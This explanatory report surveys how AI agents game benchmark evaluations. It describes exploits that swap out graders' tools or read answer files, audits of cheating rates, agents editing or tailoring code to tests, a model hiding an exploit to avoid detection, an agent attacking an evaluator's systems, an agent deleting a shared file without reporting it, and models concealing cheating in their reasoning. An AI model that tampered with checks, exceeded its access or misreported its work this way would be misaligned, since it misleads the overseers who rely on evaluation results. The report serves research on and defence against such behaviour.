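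In the last stage, BenchJack builds an exploit, runs it on the benchmark, and tries to improve it by examining the tasks it failed. A separate check then corrects any rule violations in the finished exploit and records only the tasks that the exploit really passed. A full score earned without doing the tasks is stronger evidence of a problem than a suspected flaw, which can turn out to be harmless.

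Anyone who controls the harness can produce any score, so the researchers tried to limit BenchJack to what an agent could do during a test. They set these rules:

- The exploit has to run the benchmark through its official starting program, with a normal scaffold.
- It can't change the benchmark's code before the evaluation begins.
- It can use only information that a model could see and actions that a model could take.
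- It can't rely on memorised answers, downloaded files or a mistake by the person running the evaluation.

If a benchmark has a working scaffold, BenchJack feeds the scaffold prewritten replies instead of a model's. The scores therefore show what the benchmark would accept, without a tested model having to find the exploit.

Two of the exploits seem to break these rules. MLE-bench is a set of past Kaggle competitions, and its makers split each competition's public data into training and test sets with a procedure that gives the same result every time. BenchJack's exploit downloads the original data, repeats the split and recovers the test answers. This is a serious flaw in the benchmark, but the rules forbid downloading files.

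On WebArena, the browser can open files on the computer that runs the test, including the file with each task's answer. A real agent could do this too. But on tasks with an AI judge, the prewritten replies also replaced the judge's output and marked the answer correct. On some other tasks, a substitute website displayed whatever the grader checked for. An agent that had read the reference answers could probably have satisfied a real judge, but the perfect score doesn't prove that.

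### Ten benchmarks and 219 flaws

BenchJack produced a working exploit for each of the ten benchmarks in the audit.

| Benchmark | Tasks passed by the exploit | Main flaws |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 500 | Trusted output |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 of 731 | Isolation failure, trusted output |
| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 | Isolation failure, trusted output |
| Terminal-Bench | All | Isolation failure |
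| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 | Isolation failure |
| OSWorld | 369 of 369 | Trusted output |
| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 | Shipped answers, logic gaps |
| WebArena | 812 of 812 | Shipped answers, weak matching |
| NetArena | 5,000 of 5,030 | Remote code execution |
| AgentBench | 300 of 903 | Remote code execution |

(For Terminal-Bench, the paper gives 89 tasks in its overview and 241 in its detailed results.)

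The researchers describe nine of these scores as near-perfect. SkillsBench is borderline at 89.8%, but its nine misses came from environments that failed to load, not from the grader detecting the exploit. AgentBench is the exception. Its exploit depends on the flaw in the database grader, so the exploit passed all 300 database tasks and none of the other 603.

Several of the exploits replace the grader's tools before grading starts. In Terminal-Bench, the tests run in the agent's environment after the agent has finished, and they begin by downloading the software they need. The exploit replaces the download program with one that delivers a fake test runner, which reports a pass. In SWE-bench Pro, the exploit replaces the program that reads the test results. Better tests wouldn't have stopped either exploit, since the real tests no longer decide the score.

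BenchJack reported 219 flaws, most of which affect either a single task or the whole benchmark. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, 50 flaws that each affect a different task can add at most 10 points to the score, while one flaw that affects every task can raise it from zero to 100%. Isolation failures were less common than code execution flaws or logic gaps, but they tended to affect every task. Isolation failure or trusted output was a main flaw in six of the ten benchmarks.

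The count of 219 flaws is less certain than the scores. The exploits confirm the flaws they use, but the others are based only on an AI agent's reading of the code, and some may be false alarms. The agent also assigned the severity ratings.

Building exploits revealed problems that an earlier human review had missed. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues assessed four of the same benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. They judged that all four kept the agent away from the answers, and called the evaluation process of SWE-bench Verified "secure". BenchJack later obtained the answers to WebArena and MLE-bench and passed every task in SWE-bench Verified. The benchmarks may have changed between the two reviews, but the configuration-file flaw comes from the basic way SWE-bench runs its tests.

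### What the exploits imply about published scores

BenchJack was designed to find exploits, so its results show how high a score can go without any ability, not how much of any published score came from tampering. The researchers acknowledge that they have no evidence of leading models using these exploits in normal evaluations, and that some might be hard for models to build.

The scores on SWE-bench Verified suggest that agents were not routinely tampering with it. An agent that added the configuration file whenever it couldn't fix a bug would score about 100%, but the best score in February 2026 was 80.9%. Agents may still have tampered occasionally, and evaluators could check by searching the submitted patches for the file, which has to be in the patch to work.

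CAISI's logs from 2025 contain tampering attempts, but none that worked on SWE-bench Verified. o3 came closest to BenchJack's method when it tried to make the tests use a newer, installed version of the library it was supposed to repair. In one example, it added a file that Python loads automatically at startup, much as pytest loads its configuration file. The attempt failed, but it shows that a model under test had already tried to influence the tests without editing them.

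The researchers answer the objection by saying that capable agents may find working routes themselves. They point to models that have hacked rewards without being told to, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which in one case used an exploit and then deleted it to avoid detection. NIST cites an experiment with deliberately impossible versions of common benchmarks, in which more capable models generally cheated more. It also warns that cheating may become a larger threat if more capable models get better at finding new ways to cheat.

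BenchJack is evidence that models have the necessary skill, because a coding agent built the exploits with little human help. But that agent was told to look for flaws and had access to the benchmark's code, while an agent under test normally gets only a task and an environment. Access to the code is less of an advantage on well-known benchmarks, whose code is public. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, recognised BrowseComp during a test and decrypted its answer key.

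A model can also learn to exploit flaws without being told to look for them. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, so a model that comes across a loophole in training can learn to use it regularly. After Adams and colleagues removed the leaked fixes behind Poolside's sudden gain on SWE-bench Pro, they found deeper layers of reward hacking. Most of the hacks they describe involve copying a known fix, so they are weaker evidence that training would also lead a model to tamper with the grader.

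The July 2026 breakout from OpenAI's hacking test is more direct evidence if the models were targeting the scoring system, but agents may behave differently in an ordinary evaluation.

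## How often agents game evaluations without being told to

Published rates of cheating by agents range from 0.1% to over 60%. The evaluators tested different models and also measured cheating in different ways. Some counted only the passes that an agent got by cheating, while others counted every attempt to cheat, successful or not. Some searched the logs of ordinary tests, and others built tests with a tempting shortcut in them.

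### Audits of ordinary test logs

CAISI searched logs it had already collected for other purposes, so nobody had designed the tests to provoke cheating. Because there were too many transcripts for people to read, three AI models reviewed each one (CAISI, *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). The models had a list of known ways to cheat on the benchmark, examples of what did and didn't count, and the intended solution. Each reviewer rated its confidence in a finding from 1 to 10, and CAISI kept findings that averaged at least 5. People then checked every reported case of successful cheating.

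Hamin and Edelman give the results as a share of all logs, including those of failed runs:

| Benchmark | How the agent passed | Share of all logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found the solution online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code for the specific tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Crashed the server without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

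On SWE-bench Verified, five models each attempted 498 tasks once. o3 passed two tasks by reading newer code, and o4-mini passed five by gaming the tests. On Cybench, GPT-5 found solutions online three times and o3 did so once. These counts come from very few runs, and they are lower bounds because the reviewers may have missed cases.

The CVE-Bench rate is higher because a few of its tasks had an obvious loophole. Some tasks ask the agent to use a known vulnerability to make a server stop responding, but the grader checked only whether the server had stopped, so an agent could also pass by overloading it. CAISI found several models using the same loopholes in the same few of the 15 tasks. The 4.8% rate therefore depends on those tasks as much as on the models, and closing the loopholes would remove much of it.

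Failed attempts to game evaluations were far more common than successful ones. All 14 models that CAISI checked for guessing on Cybench tried at least once to guess the secret string without solving the challenge. Some guessed in most of their attempts, but none guessed right.

In 2025, the nonprofit evaluator METR found that agents cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a general set of tasks, and in over 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, according to *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026). *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) mentions a RE-Bench case in which o3 tampered with the clock that the scoring program used. Such a large difference within one organisation's results suggests that the rate of cheating depends heavily on the choice of tasks, and that a model has no single cheating rate.

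In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, counts attempts to cheat on hacking tests. The agent in these tests has to find a secret string in a simulated network. Each task has a defined scope and rules, and an agent cheats if it takes a shortcut to the goal by leaving the scope or breaking a rule. An AI monitor reads the agent's reasoning and actions and flags violations. The monitor misses some, so AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds.

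All five models tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

- GPT-5.4: 14.1% (67 of 475 runs)
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.6%
- GPT-5.5: 11.4%
- Claude Opus 4.7: 9.1%
- Claude Mythos Preview: 7.8%

The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* confirms that each model made 475 runs. If the runs were independent, each rate has a standard error of roughly 1.5 percentage points. The difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, but the order of the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance.

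These attempts didn't necessarily raise any score. AISI's staff read the transcripts behind its published results by hand, and to the best of their knowledge, no model achieved a reported success by cheating. But in one test, a set-up mistake made the task impossible, and the model kept looking for a workaround. It eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. According to The Decoder, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were also taking a hacking test.

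### Twenty-two models on Cybench

Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode reported far more cheating on Cybench than CAISI had. They ran 22 models from seven developers once on each of the benchmark's 23 medium-difficulty tasks. The agents had a command line, Python, and tools for searching and reading the web. In the baseline condition, nobody told them not to look for solutions.

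The 506 baseline runs produced 210 passes, a pass rate of 41.5%. In 132 runs the agent passed with no sign of cheating, which gives a solve rate of 26.1%. The other 78 passes, or 15.4% of all runs, involved cheating. As a share of passes, that is

(41.5 − 26.1) / 41.5 = 37.1%.

Solving P = s + (1 − s)g from the first section with P = 0.415 and s = 0.261 gives g = 0.154 / 0.739, or about 21%. This is the share of tasks without a clean solve that the agents passed anyway.

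In another 89 runs the agent tried to cheat and still failed. Adding these to the 78 gives 167 runs with an attempt, or 33.0%. DeepSeek-R1-0528 was the only model that never tried, and it passed no tasks in the baseline condition.

The next table sets the main audits side by side. An "attempt" includes cheating that didn't lead to a pass.

| Evaluator and test | What it counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
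| CAISI, Cybench | Passes due to cheating | All runs | 0.3% |
| CAISI, internal CVE-Bench | Passes due to cheating | All runs | 4.8% |
| METR, HCAST | Reward hacking | All runs | 0.7% |
| METR, RE-Bench | Reward hacking | All runs | Over 30% |
| AISI, hacking tests | Attempts | All runs of one model | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, Cybench | Passes with signs of cheating | All runs | 15.4% |
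| Kouremetis and colleagues, Cybench | Passes with signs of cheating | Passes | 37.1% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, Cybench | Attempts | All runs | 33.0% |

The choice of denominator explains only a small part of the difference between CAISI's and Dreadnode's results on Cybench. As a share of all runs, CAISI's figure is 0.3% and Dreadnode's is 15.4%, about 50 times as high. Several other differences between the two studies would also tend to widen the gap.

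CAISI counted a run only if cheating had led to the pass. Kouremetis and colleagues counted any pass with a sign of cheating, such as a web search for the original competition's name and the word "writeup". An agent that searched, found nothing useful and solved the task by itself would therefore count as a cheat. Another audit, Meerkat, counted only successful runs in which the agent had actually used a published solution or had overwritten tests, and found 3.4%.

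Dreadnode's detector was also more likely to catch a brief violation. The researchers noticed that their AI judge overlooked cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so they added a program that searched every transcript for suspicious commands and search terms. Where the program's results differed from the judge's, they had the judge review the transcript again, and they sent any remaining conflicts to a person. CAISI had no similar check for cases its AI reviewers missed.

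The agents also differed. CAISI's logs came from models released up to 2025, and the only two that found solutions online, o3 and GPT-5, were among the newest. CAISI's agents had to reach the web through general programming tools, while Dreadnode's had dedicated web search tools. Of the 167 baseline runs with cheating, 161 involved web searches. CAISI also used all 40 Cybench tasks, not only those of medium difficulty. Nobody has tested the same models under both procedures, so how much each difference contributed is unknown.

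### Telling agents not to cheat

Kouremetis and colleagues repeated the experiment with two added instructions. The standard one told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately and not to look for the answer online or in the test environment's files. The severe one listed forbidden actions in more detail, warned that evaluators were watching, and threatened automatic failure for any violation.

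The standard instruction cut cheating attempts from 33.0% of runs to 18.6%, and the severe one cut them to 8.5%. The share of passes that involved cheating fell from 37.1% to 14.7% with the standard instruction and 5.9% with the severe one. Models responded very differently, as the four in the table show. Each cell gives the number of passes out of 23 tasks, with clean passes in brackets.

| Model | No instruction | Standard | Severe |
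|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 (8) | 20 (20) | 14 (14) |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 (2) | 11 (9) | 8 (7) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9 (7) | 6 (3) | 9 (9) |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 2 (2) | 1 (1) | 3 (1) |
| All models | 210 (132) | 204 (174) | 185 (174) |

(The total for the standard instruction covers 21 models. Grok 4.20 mostly stopped without trying the tasks in that condition, so the researchers left it out.)

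Like Jain's tests on SWE-bench Pro, the table also shows that counting only clean passes can understate ability. Kouremetis and colleagues divide passes by clean passes and conclude that cheating inflated GPT-5.4's baseline score fivefold and Claude Opus 4.8's 2.4-fold. But Opus 4.8 passed 20 tasks cleanly when told not to cheat, so its original 19 passes were a good guide to its ability. With the same instruction, GPT-5.4 went from two clean passes to nine.

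Across all 22 models, clean passes rose from 132 in the baseline to 174 with the severe instruction. If 174 is a fair estimate of how many passes the agents could get without cheating, then cheating added 36 passes to the baseline and raised the pass rate by about 7 percentage points, not 15. That estimate is uncertain because the severe instruction may have made some agents overcautious. For example, Opus 4.8 passed six fewer tasks with the severe instruction than with the standard one.

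Some models cheated more after being told not to. Gemini 3 Flash tried to cheat on 7 tasks in the baseline, 16 with the standard instruction, and none with the severe one. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed one task by cheating in the baseline and two with the standard instruction. Qwen3 Coder Next passed none by cheating in the baseline and two with the severe instruction. In a shorter online version of *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) counts four models for which the instructions backfired.

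The full paper treats the same rises as noise, which is the safer reading. When an agent attempted a task under two different instructions without cheating either time, the outcome changed between pass and fail in 18.9% of cases. The researchers estimate from this that two runs of one model can differ by about four tasks out of 23 by chance. Gemini's rise was larger, but it coincided with unusually long sessions. Comparing so many models and conditions will also produce a few large changes by chance, and the rise was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

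The way agents cheated also changed, which may matter more. Between the baseline and the severe instruction, runs with forbidden web searches fell from 161 to 25, but runs in which agents looked for answers in their own test environment rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that had never searched their environment for answers in the baseline started to do so. In seven runs with the severe instruction, an agent referred to the rule in its reasoning before breaking it. Instructions take almost no effort to add, but evaluators who use them still have to keep the answers out of reach.

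### Tasks that no one can solve honestly

Auditors of ordinary transcripts have to decide what counts as cheating. Zhong and colleagues avoid this problem in ImpossibleBench by using tasks that can't be passed honestly, so any pass must involve cheating.

The researchers start with tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and use an AI model to change the tests so that they contradict the instructions. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong value. For example, a function that counts certain whole numbers between 10 and 20 should return 2, but the altered test requires 3. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a second one that requires a different result for the same input. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discard any altered tests that the original fix or an empty patch still passes.

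The agent can read and edit the tests, and it can submit up to ten times, with feedback on which tests failed. It is told to put the written specification first, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if it finds a faulty one. The tasks are designed so that the agent can pass only by cheating, so the pass rate measures how often it cheats.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On average, all the models tested cheated on 38% of the conflicting tasks. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the simpler one-off LiveCodeBench problems.

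Agents edited the tests, wrote code that detected a particular test, or returned objects that counted as equal to any expected value. Some counted the test's calls to a function so that they could return different outputs for the same input. When Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, they edited the tests more than 79% of the time, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods. Making the tests read-only therefore helped most with models like Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating for every model, but it also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks.

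These rates describe what agents do when they are stuck, so they can't be used to correct scores on the ordinary benchmark. CAISI found no case of GPT-5 gaming the tests in 498 tasks on SWE-bench Verified, where the tests are hidden and most tasks have an honest solution. But ordinary benchmarks such as SWE-bench Pro also contain broken tasks. If agents cheat more when they can't succeed honestly, broken tasks could increase cheating as well as cause good solutions to be marked wrong.

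The prompt's wording greatly affected how often agents cheated on the LiveCodeBench problems. Zhong and colleagues tested four prompts on the conflicting version, all of which forbade changing the tests. With the loosest, which told the agent to follow the specification "and pass all tests", GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time, partly because the two instructions were incompatible. But GPT-5 and o3 also cheated more than 85% of the time when a prompt told them only to follow the specification. The strictest prompt, which told agents to stop if they found a faulty test and not to tailor the code to it, reduced cheating to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3.

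On the more complex SWE-bench tasks, prompts made less difference. A strict prompt lowered GPT-5's gaming rate on the conflicting version from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Letting agents end the task by asking for human help worked better for OpenAI's models, lowering GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

More capable models generally cheated more on the impossible tasks, but neither AISI nor Kouremetis and colleagues found a clear relationship between ability and cheating in their hacking tests. AISI thinks that much depends on how developers train each model.

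### Planted shortcuts

Another way to make cheating unmistakable is to leave a shortcut in the environment and record whether the agent takes it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, did this with 21 text-based games, including the word-guessing game Wordle. They gave the agent a simulated file system alongside each game and planted up to two of four temptations:

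- a hidden file with the solution
- a bug in the game's code that the agent could exploit to win
- a file with the opponent's instructions
- a file that let the agent insert text into what the opponent sees

A program flags when an agent uses one of these, so the measurement doesn't need a human auditor or an AI judge. The agent can still win honestly, which makes this closer to a normal benchmark than an impossible task.

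Each model played each game in five sessions of three rounds, and a session counted as hacked if the model used a shortcut in any round. The 12 models hacked 17.2% of sessions on average, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The rates also differed widely between shortcuts. Models exploited the bug in 34.8% of sessions on average, but tampered with the opponent's view in only 3.8%. GLM-5.1 read the opponent's instructions in 60.0% of sessions, while five other models never did. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution, but exploited the bug in 28% of sessions.

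The flags are reliable, but their meaning is less certain, because an agent that opens the solution file while looking around gets the same flag as one that searched for it. The method also detects only the shortcuts its designers planted.

Roth and colleagues changed one condition at a time in separate experiments with five models. Most models hacked more as the games got harder, for example when Wordle allowed fewer guesses. This fits the results from the impossible programming tasks and AISI's misconfigured test. Forbidding hacks reduced them for all five models without eliminating them. Telling agents that their existence depended on winning made little difference, and the Claude and Gemini models hacked slightly less.

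Memory had a strong effect. When agents played ten rounds of Wordle and remembered the earlier ones, they often needed several rounds to discover the hidden solution, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. If a benchmark lets an agent carry memories from one task to the next, a single discovery could therefore affect many later results.

Agents can also learn a shortcut from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked in teams with a shared record of submissions. When the record was empty and agents were told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents went on to cheat.

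In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The instructions came close to inviting cheating, so the 33% figure isn't quite a rate of unprompted cheating. The comparisons are more informative because only the agents' exposure differed. They matter for scaffolds in which several agents work on a benchmark together, because removing a bad submission from the scores isn't enough if other agents can still read it.

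*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, August 2026) extends the method of planted shortcuts to Terminal-Bench. It varies how much the prompt reveals about the shortcut, so it can test whether a general instruction also prevents exploits that nobody foresaw. Dreadnode's list of forbidden actions leaves that question open.

### How well AI judges detect cheating

Most measured rates still depend on an AI model that reads and judges transcripts. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested such judges on TRACE, a collection of 517 coding transcripts. The agent games its task in 268 of them and behaves properly in the rest. In one, the agent copies the correct labels from the test data instead of predicting them.

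Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts, with instructions to make the cheating subtle and the clean transcripts hard to recognise as clean. Three software engineers then checked them and rejected about a fifth. The resulting test is hard, but its examples of cheating may not resemble those in real logs.

The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read transcripts one at a time and 63% when it could compare them in groups. Deshpande and colleagues sometimes describe the 63% as the share of cheats detected, but by their definition it is a macro F1 score. For each class, cheating and clean, F1 combines the share of the judge's labels for that class that were correct with the share of that class's transcripts it found. The macro score is the average of the two F1 scores. These results are weak, since a judge that flipped a coin would score about 50% on the full set of 517 transcripts. That isn't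 an exact baseline, because the mix of clean and cheating transcripts varied between experiments.

Comparing transcripts helped because honest ones show the judge what normal work looks like, and judges did better when a group contained more honest transcripts. The judges had more trouble with cheats they could recognise only by understanding the purpose of the work than with cheats visible in the form of the code. The human reviewers handled both kinds well.

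AI monitors are simpler to test on transcripts from ImpossibleBench, because every passing attempt is known to be a cheat. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on LiveCodeBench problems, but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks, where an agent works on many files.

False alarms can also distort the measured rate. Suppose agents cheat in 0.3% of 10,000 runs, and a judge catches two thirds of the cheats but wrongly flags 1% of the honest runs. It will flag about 20 cheats and 100 honest runs. Without human review, the measured rate would be 1.2%, four times the true one. Human review of the flagged runs removes the false alarms but can't find the 10 cheats the judge missed, which is why CAISI and AISI call their figures lower bounds.

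An agent's written reasoning sometimes reveals that it plans to cheat. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes the reasoning of an OpenAI model in training that planned to skip the actual work because the tests wouldn't detect it, and ended with "Let's hack." But AISI found that models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write, wrote none in 87% of cheating cases. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of a forbidden action in 40% of cases.

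Asking the agent afterwards didn't work reliably either. Models didn't always admit what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI thinks some of the models may have misunderstood the rules.

### What cheating does to a time horizon

Cheating can distort an evaluation's main result far more than the rate of cheating suggests. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model completes half the time. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and cites this case when warning that cheating can, at worst, invalidate an evaluation's results entirely.

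A made-up example shows how much the scoring of cheating runs can matter. Suppose an agent honestly solves half of all two-hour tasks and a quarter of all eight-hour tasks, and cheats its way through a third of the tasks it can't solve. On eight-hour tasks, it passes 25% honestly and another 25% by cheating. If the cheating runs count as passes, it scores 50% on eight-hour tasks, the same as its honest score on two-hour tasks.

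| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 2 hours |
| Leave them out | About 3.3 hours |
| Count them as successes | 8 hours |

If the agent cheated its way through half of the tasks it couldn't otherwise solve, and those runs counted as successes, its pass rate would never fall below 50% and it would have no finite time horizon.

Counting cheating runs as failures can understate an agent's ability, as it did in Claude Opus 4.8's baseline solve rate on Cybench. Excluding those runs overstates ability, because agents are more likely to cheat on tasks they find hard, so the remaining sample is too easy. Running the tasks again with the shortcut closed avoids both problems.

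### The newest models in Gray Swan's tracker

The most recent comparison covers 20 models and comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The AI safety company launched this public record of its safety tests in December 2026. The reward hacking test measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan writes the scenarios itself and keeps them private so that they stay out of training data.

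*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists most of these results. The figures for GPT-6.2 Sol and the two Gemini 4 models come from Gray Swan's own page.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
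| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. The range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank among its nearest rivals is uncertain, but chance can't explain the difference between the top and bottom of the table. Models from the same developer also differ greatly, which fits AISI's view that training matters more than ability. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

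The scenarios resemble benchmarks in that an agent can appear to succeed without doing the job properly, and some of them let it tamper with the scorer. Others measure something broader. In one, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. That is a serious failure for an assistant, but it has little to do with inflated benchmark scores. The scenarios are also private, so agents can't look up a published solution, which was the most common way of gaming the tests in Dreadnode's work.

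For these reasons, 0.8% is not an estimate of how much of GPT-6.2 Astra's score on any benchmark comes from cheating. Results for its predecessor, GPT-5.4, show that a model's cheating rate in one set of tests can be a poor guide to its rate in another. GPT-5.4 had the lowest average rate of the 12 models in the games with planted shortcuts, at 8.5%, but the highest of the five models in AISI's hacking tests. On Cybench, with web access and no instruction against cheating, it tried to cheat on 13 of 23 tasks.

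## What the checklists ask benchmark designers to do

Cheating rates depend heavily on the shortcuts a benchmark leaves open, and designers can look for those shortcuts before release. Several research groups have published checklists to help. Two of these checklists, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist (ABC) of 2025 and the Agent-Eval Checklist of 2026, deal specifically with agents.

### How ABC was built and scored

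To find benchmarks that developers use, Zhu and colleagues went through model announcements and technical reports that eight large AI companies published between January 2024 and March 2025. They added benchmarks that had won awards at academic conferences, for a total of 78. After discarding those that consist of simple questions or short programming exercises, they based the checklist on 17 agent benchmarks.

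The items come from good practice in those 17 benchmarks, published accounts of failures, the researchers' own experience, and advice from fields such as software testing. Some go back to a single incident. The item on clearing leftover data came partly from KernelBench, which left correct outputs in the graphics chip's memory. The item on reporting the scores of trivial agents came from τ-bench, on which a null agent scored 38%.

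ABC has 43 items in three parts:

- Task validity (10 items, T.1 to T.10) covers the tools, the environment and the tasks themselves.
- Outcome validity (20 items, O.a.1 to O.i.1) covers the grader. Only the items for a benchmark's own type of grader apply, so a benchmark that uses unit tests can ignore the items on AI judges.
- Reporting (13 items, R.1 to R.13) covers what the designers publish about the benchmark, its flaws and its results.

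A benchmark gets one point for each item it meets and none for the others. Its score on each part is the share of applicable items it meets, and its overall score is the average of the three parts. The project's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, gives these percentages for the ten benchmarks they assessed:

| Benchmark | Task validity | Outcome validity | Reporting | Overall |
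|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | 90 | 100 | 92.3 | 94.1 |
| Cybench | 100 | 100 | 69.2 | 89.7 |
| GAIA | 60 | 100 | 53.8 | 71.3 |
| τ-bench | 100 | 50 | 46.2 | 65.4 |
| OSWorld | 80 | 66.7 | 46.2 | 64.3 |
| SWE-Lancer | 80 | 50 | 53.8 | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 50 | 30.8 | 60.3 |
| BIRD | 60 | 50 | 46.2 | 52.1 |
| WebArena | 40 | 50 | 46.2 | 45.4 |
| KernelBench | 80 | 0 | 53.8 | 44.6 |

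Of the ten benchmarks, seven failed on task validity, seven failed on outcome validity, and all had limitations in their reporting. A single missed item counts as a failure. MLE-bench, for example, failed on task validity only because its prompt doesn't give the versions of tools such as Python.

Benchmarks with the same percentage can also differ in how many items they missed. SWE-bench Verified and WebArena both scored 50% on outcome validity, but SWE-bench Verified missed one of two applicable items and WebArena missed five of ten. Every item within a part also has the same weight, so SWE-Lancer scored 80% on task validity even though an agent could overwrite its tests and pass every task.

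### The ABC items that bear on gaming

Two task validity items are meant to keep answers away from the agent. Designers should isolate it from the reference answers (T.5) and clear all data left over from one task before the next begins (T.4).

Another item calls for a reference solver, a program written to complete every task automatically (T.9). If it fails a task, either the task is impossible or the grader rejects correct work. A null agent detects the opposite problem, tasks that pass without any work. The reference solver also helps reduce gaming indirectly, because agents tend to cheat more on tasks they can't complete honestly.

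Designers should also look into odd results from trial runs (T.10). If agents keep failing easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible. If agents succeed only on hard tasks, they may have found a shortcut.

Under the outcome checks, an agent shouldn't be able to pass by listing every possible answer (O.b.2) or by guessing (O.b.3). When the grader checks the final state of a database or computer, that state should be complex enough that a trivial change is unlikely to produce it (O.g.3). Designers who use an AI judge should measure its accuracy (O.c.1) and make it resistant to manipulation (O.c.2). Those who use unit tests should have people check them (O.d.1) and should measure their quality (O.d.2), for example by code coverage (the share of the code that the tests run).

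The reporting items cover flaws that designers can't remove. Designers should describe these flaws, estimate their effect on the scores, and publish results for a trivial agent (R.13). GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, was the only one of the ten benchmarks to meet R.13, because its designers had reported a search engine's results. Only MLE-bench reported the statistical significance of its results.

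Zhu and colleagues wrote a model report on the database benchmark BIRD to demonstrate these items. It includes a null agent's score (0%), a human expert's score (92.96%) and an estimate that 11.65% of the reference queries are wrong. If e is this error rate and p is an agent's measured pass rate, the report estimates the true success rate as

e + (1 − 2e)p.

For the top system, which scored 74.9%, this gives 69.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 66.8% to 71.4%. Its true rank could be anywhere from 1st to 13th.

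The formula assumes that a wrong reference query always reverses the verdict, and that wrong references are as common among passes as among failures. In practice, a wrong reference will often reject both correct and incorrect queries. If wrong references rejected every query, and the system did as well on the affected tasks as on the others, its true success rate would be 74.9 / (1 − 0.1165), or 84.8%, which is far outside the published interval. An estimate of a flaw's effect is useful only if readers can see and question its assumptions.

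### The security questions in the Agent-Eval Checklist

The Agent-Eval Checklist in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* has 30 yes-or-no questions in seven categories. Most correspond to one or more of the paper's eight classes of flaw.

| Category | Questions | What designers should do, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation (I) | 6 | Run the grader outside the agent's environment, keep answers out of it, and make test files read-only |
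| Input handling (H) | 4 | Never run text from the agent as a program, and check its format first |
| AI judges (J) | 5 | Mark where the agent's text starts and ends, remove anything that looks like an instruction, and compare verdicts with fixed rules |
| Scoring (S) | 5 | Avoid loose matching of short answers, and try answers that should fail |
| Evaluation logic (L) | 3 | Make sure every task goes through the full grading process, and run a null agent on all of them |
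| Permissions (P) | 5 | Give the agent only the powers and internet access that the task requires |
| Adversarial testing (A) | 2 | Review the grader's code as an attacker would, and attack the whole evaluation before release |

For every input the grader reads, the reviewer should ask what would happen if the agent controlled it. ABC's validity questions are about whether passing means that the agent completed the task and has the ability being tested.

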